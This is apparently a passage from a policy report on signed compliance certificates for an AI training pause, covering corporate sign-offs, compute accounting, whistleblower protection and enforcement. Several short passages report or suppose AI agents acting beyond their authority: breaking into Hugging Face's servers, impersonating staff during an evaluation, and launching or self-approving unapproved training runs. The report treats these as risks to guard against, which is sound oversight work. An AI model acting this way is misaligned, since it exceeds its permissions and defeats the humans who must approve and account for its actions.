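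Ken Winer, a lawyer quoted in *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004), singled out the allegation about Angel's word as a signal that a chief executive needs more than "conclusory assurances" from a colleague. That is a good reading of the SEC's position, but no court ruled on it. Kushner settled without admitting or denying the allegations, paid $60,000 and accepted a permanent ban from running a public company, according to the SEC's *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Inc., et al* (2005). The case was also easy, since Kushner had been hearing all day that the audit was unfinished. A chief executive with detailed sub-certifications and no warning would have a much better defense.

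The SEC also sued Angel, although he had signed neither document. Junior staff who help with a false filing are therefore already at some risk, even if they do not sign the certificate.

A chain of sub-certifications seems worth having if the law limits how much it protects the person at the top. A pause law could let officers rely on a sub-certification only if they had compared it with evidence its author did not control, such as the data centre's power records. This would give the chief executive a reason to read the forms and staff a reason to expect questions about them.

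### Health-care staff who sign for the government

A Sarbanes-Oxley sub-certification stays inside the company, but in American health care, some employees below the top executives sign statements that the government relies on. They do so under corporate integrity agreements, which the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) writes and enforces. Companies typically accept these agreements when they settle allegations of fraud against programs such as Medicare.

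HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with the drug company Veloxis lists sixteen jobs whose holders must certify compliance every year. They include three regional business directors, the heads of marketing for individual drugs, and the chief medical officer. The chief executive is not on the list, though the inspector general can add people. Each signer states that they have been trained, that their job includes ensuring their department's compliance, and that to the best of their knowledge the department complies. They also acknowledge that the statement is "being provided to and relied upon by [Veloxis] and the United States".

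Two features of this arrangement would suit a training pause. Signers answer only for their own department and accept in writing that its compliance is part of their job, which makes it harder to shift blame up or down the hierarchy. They can also note exceptions below the certification rather than refuse to sign, and anyone who still can't sign must explain why in writing. Law Insider's *Common use of Management Certifications Clause in Contracts* describes an agreement at another company, Progenity, that also required a written process for completing the certification, which could include reports to review and sub-certifications to collect first.

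The practice is old enough to count as workable. HHS OIG's *Quest Diagnostics Incorporated Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2009) already covered the laboratory company's vice presidents and sales directors. But the statement is very broad. A regional sales director can hardly know whether everyone in the region followed every federal health-care rule, so the certification relies heavily on the qualifier "to the best of my knowledge."

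The penalty in these agreements falls on the company. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Modern Nuclear makes a false certification a material breach, for which the inspector general can exclude the company from federal health programs for up to five years. Many health-care businesses could not survive that. After Oglethorpe breached its 2021 agreement, the company and its top three executives began a ten-year exclusion in July 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS OIG flexes enforcement muscle on corporate integrity agreements*. The law firm's account does not connect the breach to a false certification, so the case is better evidence of how severe the penalty can be than of the value of the signatures.

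No single customer matters as much to an AI developer as Medicare does to a healthcare provider. The nearest equivalent would probably be permission to operate large groups of chips, which a regulator could suspend if anyone on the list of signers gave a false certificate.

### Which staff would know about a large run

A signature carries information only if the signer would know about a violation. At an AI developer, that knowledge is spread across several jobs.

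| Role | What this person would see of a large run | What this person could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training lead | Its purpose, its size and the model it builds on | A run by a separate team |
| Cluster operator, who keeps the chips running | How many chips a job uses, and for how long | What a mislabelled job is really doing |
| Whoever buys, rents or allocates chips | How much capacity the company has, and which team holds it | What a team does with its share |
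| Data engineer | Text or practice tasks prepared for a new model | Whether the run ever began |
| Engineer on a released product | Chips taken away from the product | Nearly everything else |
| Safety tester | A new model, if a colleague hands it over | Models that never reach the testers |

The training lead, the cluster operator and the person who allocates chips should sign. The training lead knows what a run is for, the cluster operator knows how big it is, and the person who allocates chips is the most likely to notice capacity rented from another company. Data engineers are a reasonable addition. Product engineers, safety testers, lawyers and sales staff need not sign, because they could honestly certify that they knew of no prohibited training even if their company was running a large prohibited job. A chief executive whose staff had told them nothing could do the same, but should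 sign anyway because it is their duty to ask.

Narrow statements from people in different roles can also expose a violation that no single signer has noticed. Suppose a cluster operator certifies that 40,000 chips spent the quarter answering users' questions, because the workload was labeled that way, while the head of the product certifies that the product used only 15,000. Both believe their statements are true, but a regulator who compares them will ask about the other 25,000 chips. Companies usually send everyone the same general questionnaire, which would not reveal the discrepancy.

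Automation could leave gaps in the chain of sign-offs. Sampath (2026) describes the problem in accounting, where an AI model may propose an entry in the books and the certifying officer may find that nobody further down can explain it. AI agents could launch and adjust training jobs in the same way. A pause law would have to make a named person answerable for each agent's jobs, or there might be nobody to sign for even the largest training run of the quarter.

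### How much twenty signatures reveal

The example of the regulator who starts out 90% confident extends easily to several signers. In that example, staff sign 98% of the time if the company is keeping the pause and 90% of the time if they know that it isn't, and one signature raises the regulator's confidence to about 91%. Now suppose that 20 people who would all know about a prohibited run decide independently. The chance that all of them sign is

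at a company keeping the pause: 0.98^20 ≈ 0.668

at a company breaking it: 0.90^20 ≈ 0.122.

If all 20 sign, the regulator's confidence becomes

(0.90 × 0.668) / (0.90 × 0.668 + 0.10 × 0.122) ≈ 98%.

That is about as much as the regulator would learn from a clean inspection in the earlier example. A violator can expect two of 20 informed staff to refuse to sign, even though each is very likely to lie.

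But a third of the compliant companies would also have at least one refusal, so the regulator has to count refusals before reacting to them.

| Refusals among 20 informed, independent signers | Confidence that the company is keeping the pause |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 23% |

A single refusal tells the regulator almost nothing about whether a company is complying, because it is about equally likely at a compliant company and at a violator. Honest people sometimes refuse out of caution, and a violator has a good chance of persuading all but one of its staff to sign. UCSB's presumption of a systemic problem would therefore be too strong for one refusal among twenty, although the regulator should still ask the person for their reasons. Three refusals would justify an immediate inspection.

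The value of additional signatures depends on whether staff decide independently. If all 20 do whatever the head of research does, the regulator learns no more from their signatures than from one, and confidence stays near 91%. Pressure to sign may also be more common at companies with something to hide. Suppose staff at compliant companies decide for themselves, while staff at violators all follow the leader. All 20 then sign at 67% of compliant companies and 90% of violators, so 20 signatures lower the regulator's confidence slightly, to 87%.

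Signatures from people who wouldn't know about a violation don't help either, because these people sign at the same rate whether or not the company is breaking the pause. If only 5 of the 20 signers would know about a training run, getting all 20 signatures raises confidence that the company is complying to 93%. But at about a quarter of all companies, at least one of the 15 uninformed people refuses to sign, so the regulator would do better not to ask them.

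The rates are invented, but they support having a short list of signers who see different parts of the operation and send their statements straight to the regulator. The developer should not collect the forms, because the head of research could then see who has not signed and talk to them, much as nearly three-quarters of EY's respondents follow up informally on late forms.

### What junior staff should risk

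It may take a smaller penalty to deter an engineer than an executive. In the earlier deterrence calculation, the engineer gained 2 units by going along. Signing falsely carried an expected penalty of 2.5 units, based on a 5% chance of detection, a 50% chance of conviction if detected, and a sanction of 100 units. Signing would leave the engineer 0.5 units worse off, so the engineer refuses. This assumes the engineer loses nothing by refusing. If refusing carries a 30% chance of losing a job worth 10 units to the engineer, the expected loss from refusing is 3 units, which is more than the 0.5 lost by signing, so the engineer signs.

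Lawmakers could reverse this by raising the sanction for a false signature from 100 units to more than 200. The expected penalty would then exceed 5, and the net expected loss from signing would exceed 3. Alternatively, they could cut the chance of dismissal below 5%. Protecting engineers' jobs is the better option, because a heavier sanction would also frighten honest engineers who worry about mistakes. For junior staff, a fine or a temporary ban from certifying roles would probably be enough for most false statements, with prison reserved for people who helped plan the deception.

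The Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from compelling people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case, complicates any rule that forces engineers to sign. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a gambler who had not registered for a tax on bookmaking, because registering would have helped prosecutors convict him of gambling. Three years later, in *California v. Byers*, the Court upheld a law that requires drivers to stop after an accident and give their names. A training certificate falls somewhere between the two, because it applies to a lawful industry, as the traffic law applied to ordinary drivers, but requires signers to state directly whether a violation took place. If prohibited training were a crime, an engineer who had worked on it could probably refuse to answer.

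The right to stay silent does not cover lying. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that even a bare "no" to federal investigators can be a false statement under Section 1001. An engineer with something to hide may therefore stay silent but may not sign a false certification.

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects only people whose own answers could incriminate them. If the law excused only those people, a refusal would be close to a confession. Drafters could avoid this by letting any employee below the certifying officers decline without penalty, and by promising not to use an employee's truthful statement to prosecute that employee. The regulator would lose little, because companies have no such privilege, and it could still demand the developer's logs after a refusal.

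### Protection for those who refuse

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused them of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers said that OpenAI had put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its AI agents came to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

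OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. The public evidence does not settle who is right. The dispute did not involve a certificate, but the researchers' letter said they feared that communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety. Even without knowing who was right, an engineer deciding whether to sign could draw a lesson from the fact that three people who dealt with safety lost their jobs, and that at least one of them believed he had been doing what the company wanted. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, later that month, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's "model pause" in place until independent oversight exists.

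Existing law would only partly protect someone who refused to sign. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud, but a secret training run might not defraud investors. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. Both laws require the employee to report something, and refusing to sign a form may not count as a report.

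A pause law could state that declining to sign counts as a protected report. If the developer dismissed or demoted the employee within, say, a year, it would have to prove that it had another reason. The OpenAI dispute suggests that developers would often cite confidentiality, which is hard for an outsider to assess. The law should therefore specify what an employee asked to sign may tell the regulator, including technical secrets, so that the developer cannot treat an honest explanation as a leak.

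It would be better still if the employer never learned who had refused. Keeping a refusal secret is hard for a chief executive but feasible for one engineer among twenty, provided that the regulator does not reveal it by inspecting the company immediately afterward. If the regulator also inspected some AI companies at random every quarter, an employer could not infer from an inspection that anyone had refused to sign.

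## What a certificate about AI training could say, and what would prove it false

Protecting people who refuse to sign is useful only if the certificate says something specific enough to refuse. The U.S. Department of Commerce came close to drafting such a statement in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule it never finalised. A company that had reported a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster of chips, would have had to email the department an "affirmation of no applicable activities" in each of the next seven quarters if it had nothing further to report. The rule would not have required a named person to sign. A company that had never reported a run would have had nothing to affirm, so a developer could have hidden its first large run without having to lie about it.

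A pause would need a stricter certificate. How well the certificate worked would depend partly on how AI training differs from the financial accounts that officers certify under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### How a training run differs from a set of accounts

| | Company accounts | A training pause | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer vouches for | A fair overall picture, built partly on estimates | Whether any run passed a limit | Stronger, except near the limit |
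| Definitions | Accounting standards that took decades to settle | Disputes over what counts as training and how to measure it | Weaker |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit | Little or none | Weaker |
| Private claimants | Investors who lost money | Nobody obvious | Weaker |
| The government's interest | No stake in the fraud | May want the training to continue | Weaker |

The main advantage of a certificate about training is that it leaves less room for judgment than a financial one. A finance chief can defend a wrong figure as an honest estimate, for instance of how many customers will pay their bills. An officer whose company trained a model with three times the permitted computation can claim not to have known about the run, but can't call the excess a matter of opinion. The certificate is also riskier for honest officers to sign, because it covers every job on every chip, and one overlooked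 run makes it false.

The advantage shrinks near the limit. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission, criticizes the lack of a standard method for measuring the computation used in training. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the same law let developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^25 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^26.

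False accounts often conflict with records that outsiders hold. An auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, or a customer to confirm a purchase. During a pause, cloud providers, electricity suppliers and chip sellers could provide similar checks on AI developers. A developer that rents its chips would find it harder to hide a training run than one that owns its data centres and generates its own power. But somebody has to ask for the records, and the auditors promised under the White House Accord may not.

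Investors who lose money on false accounts can sue, and their lawyers look for evidence that the SEC has missed. A secret training run, however, might make a developer's shareholders richer, at least until someone discovered it. The clearest victims would be rivals that had kept the pause and members of the public who bore the risk. European law lets companies that build on a developer's model complain to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules, but they cannot win damages that way. A pause law could let rivals sue, since they would have a strong motive and might hear rumours from engineers who had changed jobs. Rivals might also sue to obtain a competitor's secrets, so a court would have to restrict who saw the evidence.

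### A sample certificate

This draft takes its limit of 10^26 operations from the FRONTIER Act. The other details are invented.

1. **Period.** This certificate covers July 1 to September 30, 2027.
2. **Entities.** It covers the company, every entity that the company controls or that controls it, and anyone who trains models for their use, in any country.
3. **Limit.** No model trained by these entities in this period passed 10^26 operations, counting all earlier training of that model and of any model it was built from. No model that had passed the limit before the pause has received more than 10^24 further operations since.
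4. **Training.** Training means any process that changes a model's weights, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging. The count includes the production of unpublished training data. It makes no difference whether a person or a program started the work.
5. **Inquiry.** I have compared the job logs with the chip inventory, power records and cloud bills. The attached sheet gives the number of chip-hours that they leave unexplained.
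6. **Exceptions.** I have listed every gap in those records that I know of, every model whose estimated total exceeds 7.7 × 10^25 operations, and every training job that no person approved.
7. **Knowledge.** Clause 5 is true without qualification. The rest is true to my knowledge, and I have not avoided learning anything that might make it false.

### The period and the companies covered

If the limit applied to each quarter separately, a developer could spread a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations evenly over two quarters and truthfully certify both. Clause 3 prevents this by counting all earlier work on the model. The developer might then claim that most of the training happened before the pause and that it has done only permitted work since.

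Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during a run, could contradict that claim. The register of jobs that Scher and Thiergart propose would include them, along with the data, settings and random seed needed to repeat the run. Because a developer could put a false date on a file, the developer should also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint every week. This short code, computed from the file, reveals nothing about the weights but lets the regulator check later whether the file existed in that form when the fingerprint was sent.

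Clause 2 is there because a developer could have someone else do the training. The FRONTIER Act shows how easily a definition can leave a gap. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under another's control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could leave out a subsidiary the developer owns directly. A court might well read the bill more sensibly, but a pause law should not rely on courts to close the gap.

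A start-up the developer doesn't own is a harder case. It could hire some of the developer's engineers, rent chips with the developer's money and license the finished model to the developer. "Anyone who trains models for their use" is meant to cover this, though the start-up would say it was training the model for itself. Payments, cloud bills and the engineers' employment records could show otherwise. Baker and colleagues propose checking who owns randomly chosen chips and where they are, from manufacture until destruction. These checks could reveal a stock of chips that neither company had listed.

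### Adding up the computation

A developer can estimate the size of a run by multiplying four numbers:

operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. *Thomson (2026)*, a technical report on a family of AI models, uses this method, which comes from the EU guidelines. A company can evidently keep a careful count, since the report even separately counts the 32 chips that scored the model's answers during each stage of reinforcement learning.

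The utilisation figure used in the calculation can decide whether a run's total falls within the legal limit. Suppose 30,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, train a model for 90 days. The total is 9.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, just under the limit, and 1.04 × 10^26 at 45%, which is over it. An officer who wanted to sign could accept the 40% figure without asking where it came from, although the run's own performance logs would normally record the actual utilisation.

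An inspector could also calculate the total from the model itself. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each token, or fragment of text, in training. A model with 500 billion weights that trained on 35 trillion tokens needed about

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

For models that use only some of their weights for each token, this figure includes only those weights. If it differs greatly from the figure based on the chips, somebody has made a mistake or is lying.

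A developer could also halve its total by counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce proposal, they would count as two. Modern chips can work faster with less precise numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and the certificate should do the same.

With a 30% margin of error, a developer can be confident of staying under 10^26 only if its estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^25, since 7.7 × 1.3 ≈ 10. Clause 6 therefore requires a list of models with estimates above that figure. The signer does not have to admit a breach, but inspectors can see from the list which models to measure themselves.

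Models that were already over the limit need a separate rule. The best models on the market have very likely passed 10^26, so a ban on adding anything to them would stop even small safety repairs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 10^23 further operations on models that predate the agreement, a tenth of its limit for new ones. Clause 3 allows 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 limit. A developer might make ten copies of an old model, train each up to the full allowance and merge them, so the certificate has to count the added training of all ten copies together. The copies' checkpoints would show where the merged model came from.

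The right limit may also change. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that any rule based on a computation threshold must either cover many models or raise the threshold over time. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it. This is sensible for a disclosure law, which would otherwise cover more and more ordinary companies. In a pause it could be a serious flaw, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Officers could then truthfully certify compliance every quarter while the models became more dangerous.

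### What counts as training

Developers used to do most of their training in one long run on text and images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, they now follow this with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. They also increasingly use synthetic data, which other programs generate. Three documents treat these activities differently.

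| Activity | FRONTIER Act | EU guidelines | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts toward the model's total | Counts toward the model's total | Has its own, lower limit |
| Generating private training data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded data | Outside the definition of a training run |
| Training the models that go into a merger | Not mentioned | Counts | No rule for adding them together |
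| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Not mentioned | Does not count | Each is a run of its own if it trains a model |

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate private practice problems. The total is 8.5 × 10^25 under the FRONTIER Act, which is legal, but 1.05 × 10^26 under the European Commission's method, which also counts the practice problems, and that is illegal. An officer who honestly certified compliance using the first definition could be committing a crime under the second.

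The FRONTIER Act also counts any "other substantial modification" of a model, but defines that as a significant change in how the developer deploys it. A developer that has not released a model might argue that it has made no such change. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count anyway, because the bill names them. The most obvious gap is merging, which the bill mentions in the section on emergency orders but not in the definition of a frontier model.

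*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* objects to counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, on the grounds that developers seldom use a whole generated dataset and cannot isolate the computation behind the part they keep. Under the European Commission rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation for all 100, so it doesn't need to isolate the computation for the 10. It still has to know which model the samples were for, and one dataset may serve several models. The simplest solution for a pause is to count the whole dataset toward each model. This overstates the computation, but a developer can allow for that by staying well below the limit.

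A company that lied about generating training data would most likely label the work as answering users' questions. Customer bills would help expose the lie, because they show roughly how many chips customers used. The company might say that its own staff used the rest, which is plausible at an AI developer, so inspectors would also need to see where the chips sent their output. Answers to users leave the data centre, while training data usually goes into the company's own storage.

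The certificate would not cover progress made through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The EU guidelines don't count the computation that trained the larger model, and a pause that counted it would be hard to design without forbidding most work on small models. A developer could therefore use an old model that is over the limit to train a series of increasingly capable small ones, and truthfully certify that each had stayed below the limit.

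### The signer's inquiry and state of mind

An officer might review only a summary that the head of research prepared. Clause 5 makes this risky by requiring a comparison between records that different people keep. If a log shows 30,000 H100s as idle all quarter, the electricity bill should be much lower than if they had been training. At full load they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment.

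The clause requires the officer to report the number of unexplained chip-hours as well as give an assurance. A figure of 5 million would be useful to the regulator even if nobody had done anything wrong. A false figure is also easier to disprove than a false claim to have been careful. The file system's access records would show whether the officer, or anyone working for the officer, had opened the logs before the officer signed.

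*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* describes how chips might eventually do much of this verification. They would issue a receipt for every job, and the developer could use the receipts to prove that the jobs accounted for all its computing capacity and that none belonged to a forbidden run, without revealing what the jobs were. If that became reliable, the officer would mostly be certifying that the company had no other chips.

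A dishonest signer could bury an important exception among hundreds of trivial ones. A fixed form would help by listing each exception on its own line with the job, the number of chips, the hours and the person responsible, so the regulator could sort the entries by size. Maintenance tickets and staff messages would show whether the signer had left out a gap that people in the company were discussing.

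Clause 7 deals with officers who prefer not to know the facts. US export rules already define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and they allow investigators to infer knowledge when a person deliberately avoids the facts. The U.S. Department of Commerce proposal borrowed this definition, although the word "knowledge" did not appear in any of its reporting duties. A pause law could make it a crime to knowingly sign a false certificate and impose a civil fine for a careless inquiry.

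### When an AI agent starts the run

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can start a training job much as an engineer would. If the certificate ruled out only prohibited training that employees started, it could be true while a prohibited run started by an agent continued. Clause 4 therefore covers work that a program starts.

An officer can truthfully certify which agents had permission to start training, how many chips each could use, whether the log recorded every job, and whether a person reviewed every job above a certain size. These are facts about the company's controls, whereas no officer can honestly promise that agents will never do something unexpected. If the company can't establish one of these facts, the officer should list the gap as an exception.

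The log has to keep a running total of operations for each model and everything built from it, because many small jobs can together exceed the limit. Suppose a model has already received 7 × 10^25 operations, and agents fine-tune it 400 times in a quarter, using 10^23 operations each time. Each job is a thousandth of the 10^26 limit and might not trigger an alarm, but together they add 4 × 10^25, which brings the model's total to 1.1 × 10^26.

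A person's name in the approval column may also be unreliable. *Epoch AI's Our latest work* lists an incident report about three events in October 2026, in which agents probed the group's website and impersonated staff during another organisation's evaluation. An agent with access to an engineer's account might similarly impersonate the engineer to approve its own training job. For large jobs, the company could require the engineer to touch a physical security key, which software cannot do.

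A company could also give its officers the excuse of ignorance by leaving all the monitoring to software. If one agent starts a run and another records a warning that nobody reads, no person knows about the warning yet. The law could require a named person to read serious warnings within a day or two, and could treat an unread one as evidence of a careless inquiry.

An officer who discovers an unapproved run needs a way to disclose it without confessing to a crime. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a rule for governments that would also suit companies. Under that rule, whoever discovers a run over the limit must report it and stop it, and may resume only with approval. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report the "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours, but the bill does not define the phrase, so a company could argue that an AI agent's unapproved training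 job was a mistake rather than a loss of control. The certificate should therefore include a question specifically about training jobs that agents started without approval.

A certificate is true if the officer who signs it has stopped the run and listed it. Repeated reports of such runs should still lead to an inspection, because a developer could give its agents vague instructions, let them train for weeks, and then announce that it had discovered the problem.

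### Signers and computers abroad

The U.S. Department of Commerce proposal covered American companies "including foreign branches" and anyone located in the United States. A branch is part of the company, but a subsidiary incorporated abroad is legally separate, and the proposal did not mention subsidiaries. The sample certificate covers foreign subsidiaries because clause 2 is based on control, regardless of where a company is registered.

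American law can often apply to someone who lies to a US agency from abroad. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the Supreme Court held that laws against defrauding the government can apply to citizens abroad even when Congress has not said so. Bringing the liar to court is harder, because many countries will not extradite their own citizens, and some will not extradite anyone for an act that is legal there. A developer could therefore give the certifying job to someone who never visits the United States.

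A pause law could require an officer living in the United States to sign for the whole group, and require the head of each foreign site to provide a supporting statement. Requiring both is better than requiring only one, because prosecutors can reach the American officer but may not be able to reach the head of a foreign site, who knows more about what happens there than the officer, who may know little. In an international pause, the draft treaty's approach would be better still, because each government would have to stop prohibited training by anyone in its territory and could prosecute the people there.

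The evidence may also be abroad, where a cloud company might refuse to hand over its records or local law might forbid it to. The regulator could require developers who use foreign chips either to choose an operator that has agreed in advance to share its logs and bills, or to count the chips toward the limit as if they had spent the whole quarter training a single model at full speed. Most developers would quickly find an operator willing to share.

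### Who would prosecute

Only the US Attorney General could enforce an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. State attorneys general could sue over the bill's disclosure and verification requirements, but not over a secret training run that violated such an order. If a certificate followed the same pattern, its enforcement would depend on one official, whom the president can dismiss.

That was much less of a problem in 2002. The federal government did not need Enron's accounts to be false, but it may well want the model that a secret training run would produce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which drafted the 2024 proposal within the Commerce Department, wrote that the government must be ready to ensure that such models "are available to the defense industrial base". One purpose of the reports was to help officials decide whether they needed to "stimulate development". The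 proposal was based on the Defense Production Act, which also lets the president take sworn testimony. The government could have asked for sworn answers about training under a law meant to secure military supplies.

At the launch of the White House Accord, the vice president also said that the present administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A government that ordered a pause would presumably have changed its mind. It could change it again if a rival country seemed to be catching up, and might then prefer not to look closely at its own developers' certificates.

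Officials might go further and privately encourage a training run. If they assured an officer that the run was legal, the officer could cite that assurance as a defense in court. The certificate should therefore explicitly cover government work and list classified runs in an annex that inspectors with security clearance could read. In an international pause, other countries would want some of those inspectors to be their own, and a government with something to hide would probably refuse.

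Other enforcers, such as the European Commission, would help. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the EU's rules on AI models. It has less reason to protect an American developer, but it can fine only the company and cannot imprison the person who signed. A pause law could also give employees a share of any fine their evidence led to, which would at least force the government to respond to them.

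When the government is reluctant to prosecute, a signed certificate still has one advantage over an informal promise, because it can be used after the administration changes. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so an officer who lied with one administration's approval might face charges under the next. A presidential pardon could remove that risk. It would not cover state crimes, but the FRONTIER Act would probably prevent states from requiring their own certificates.
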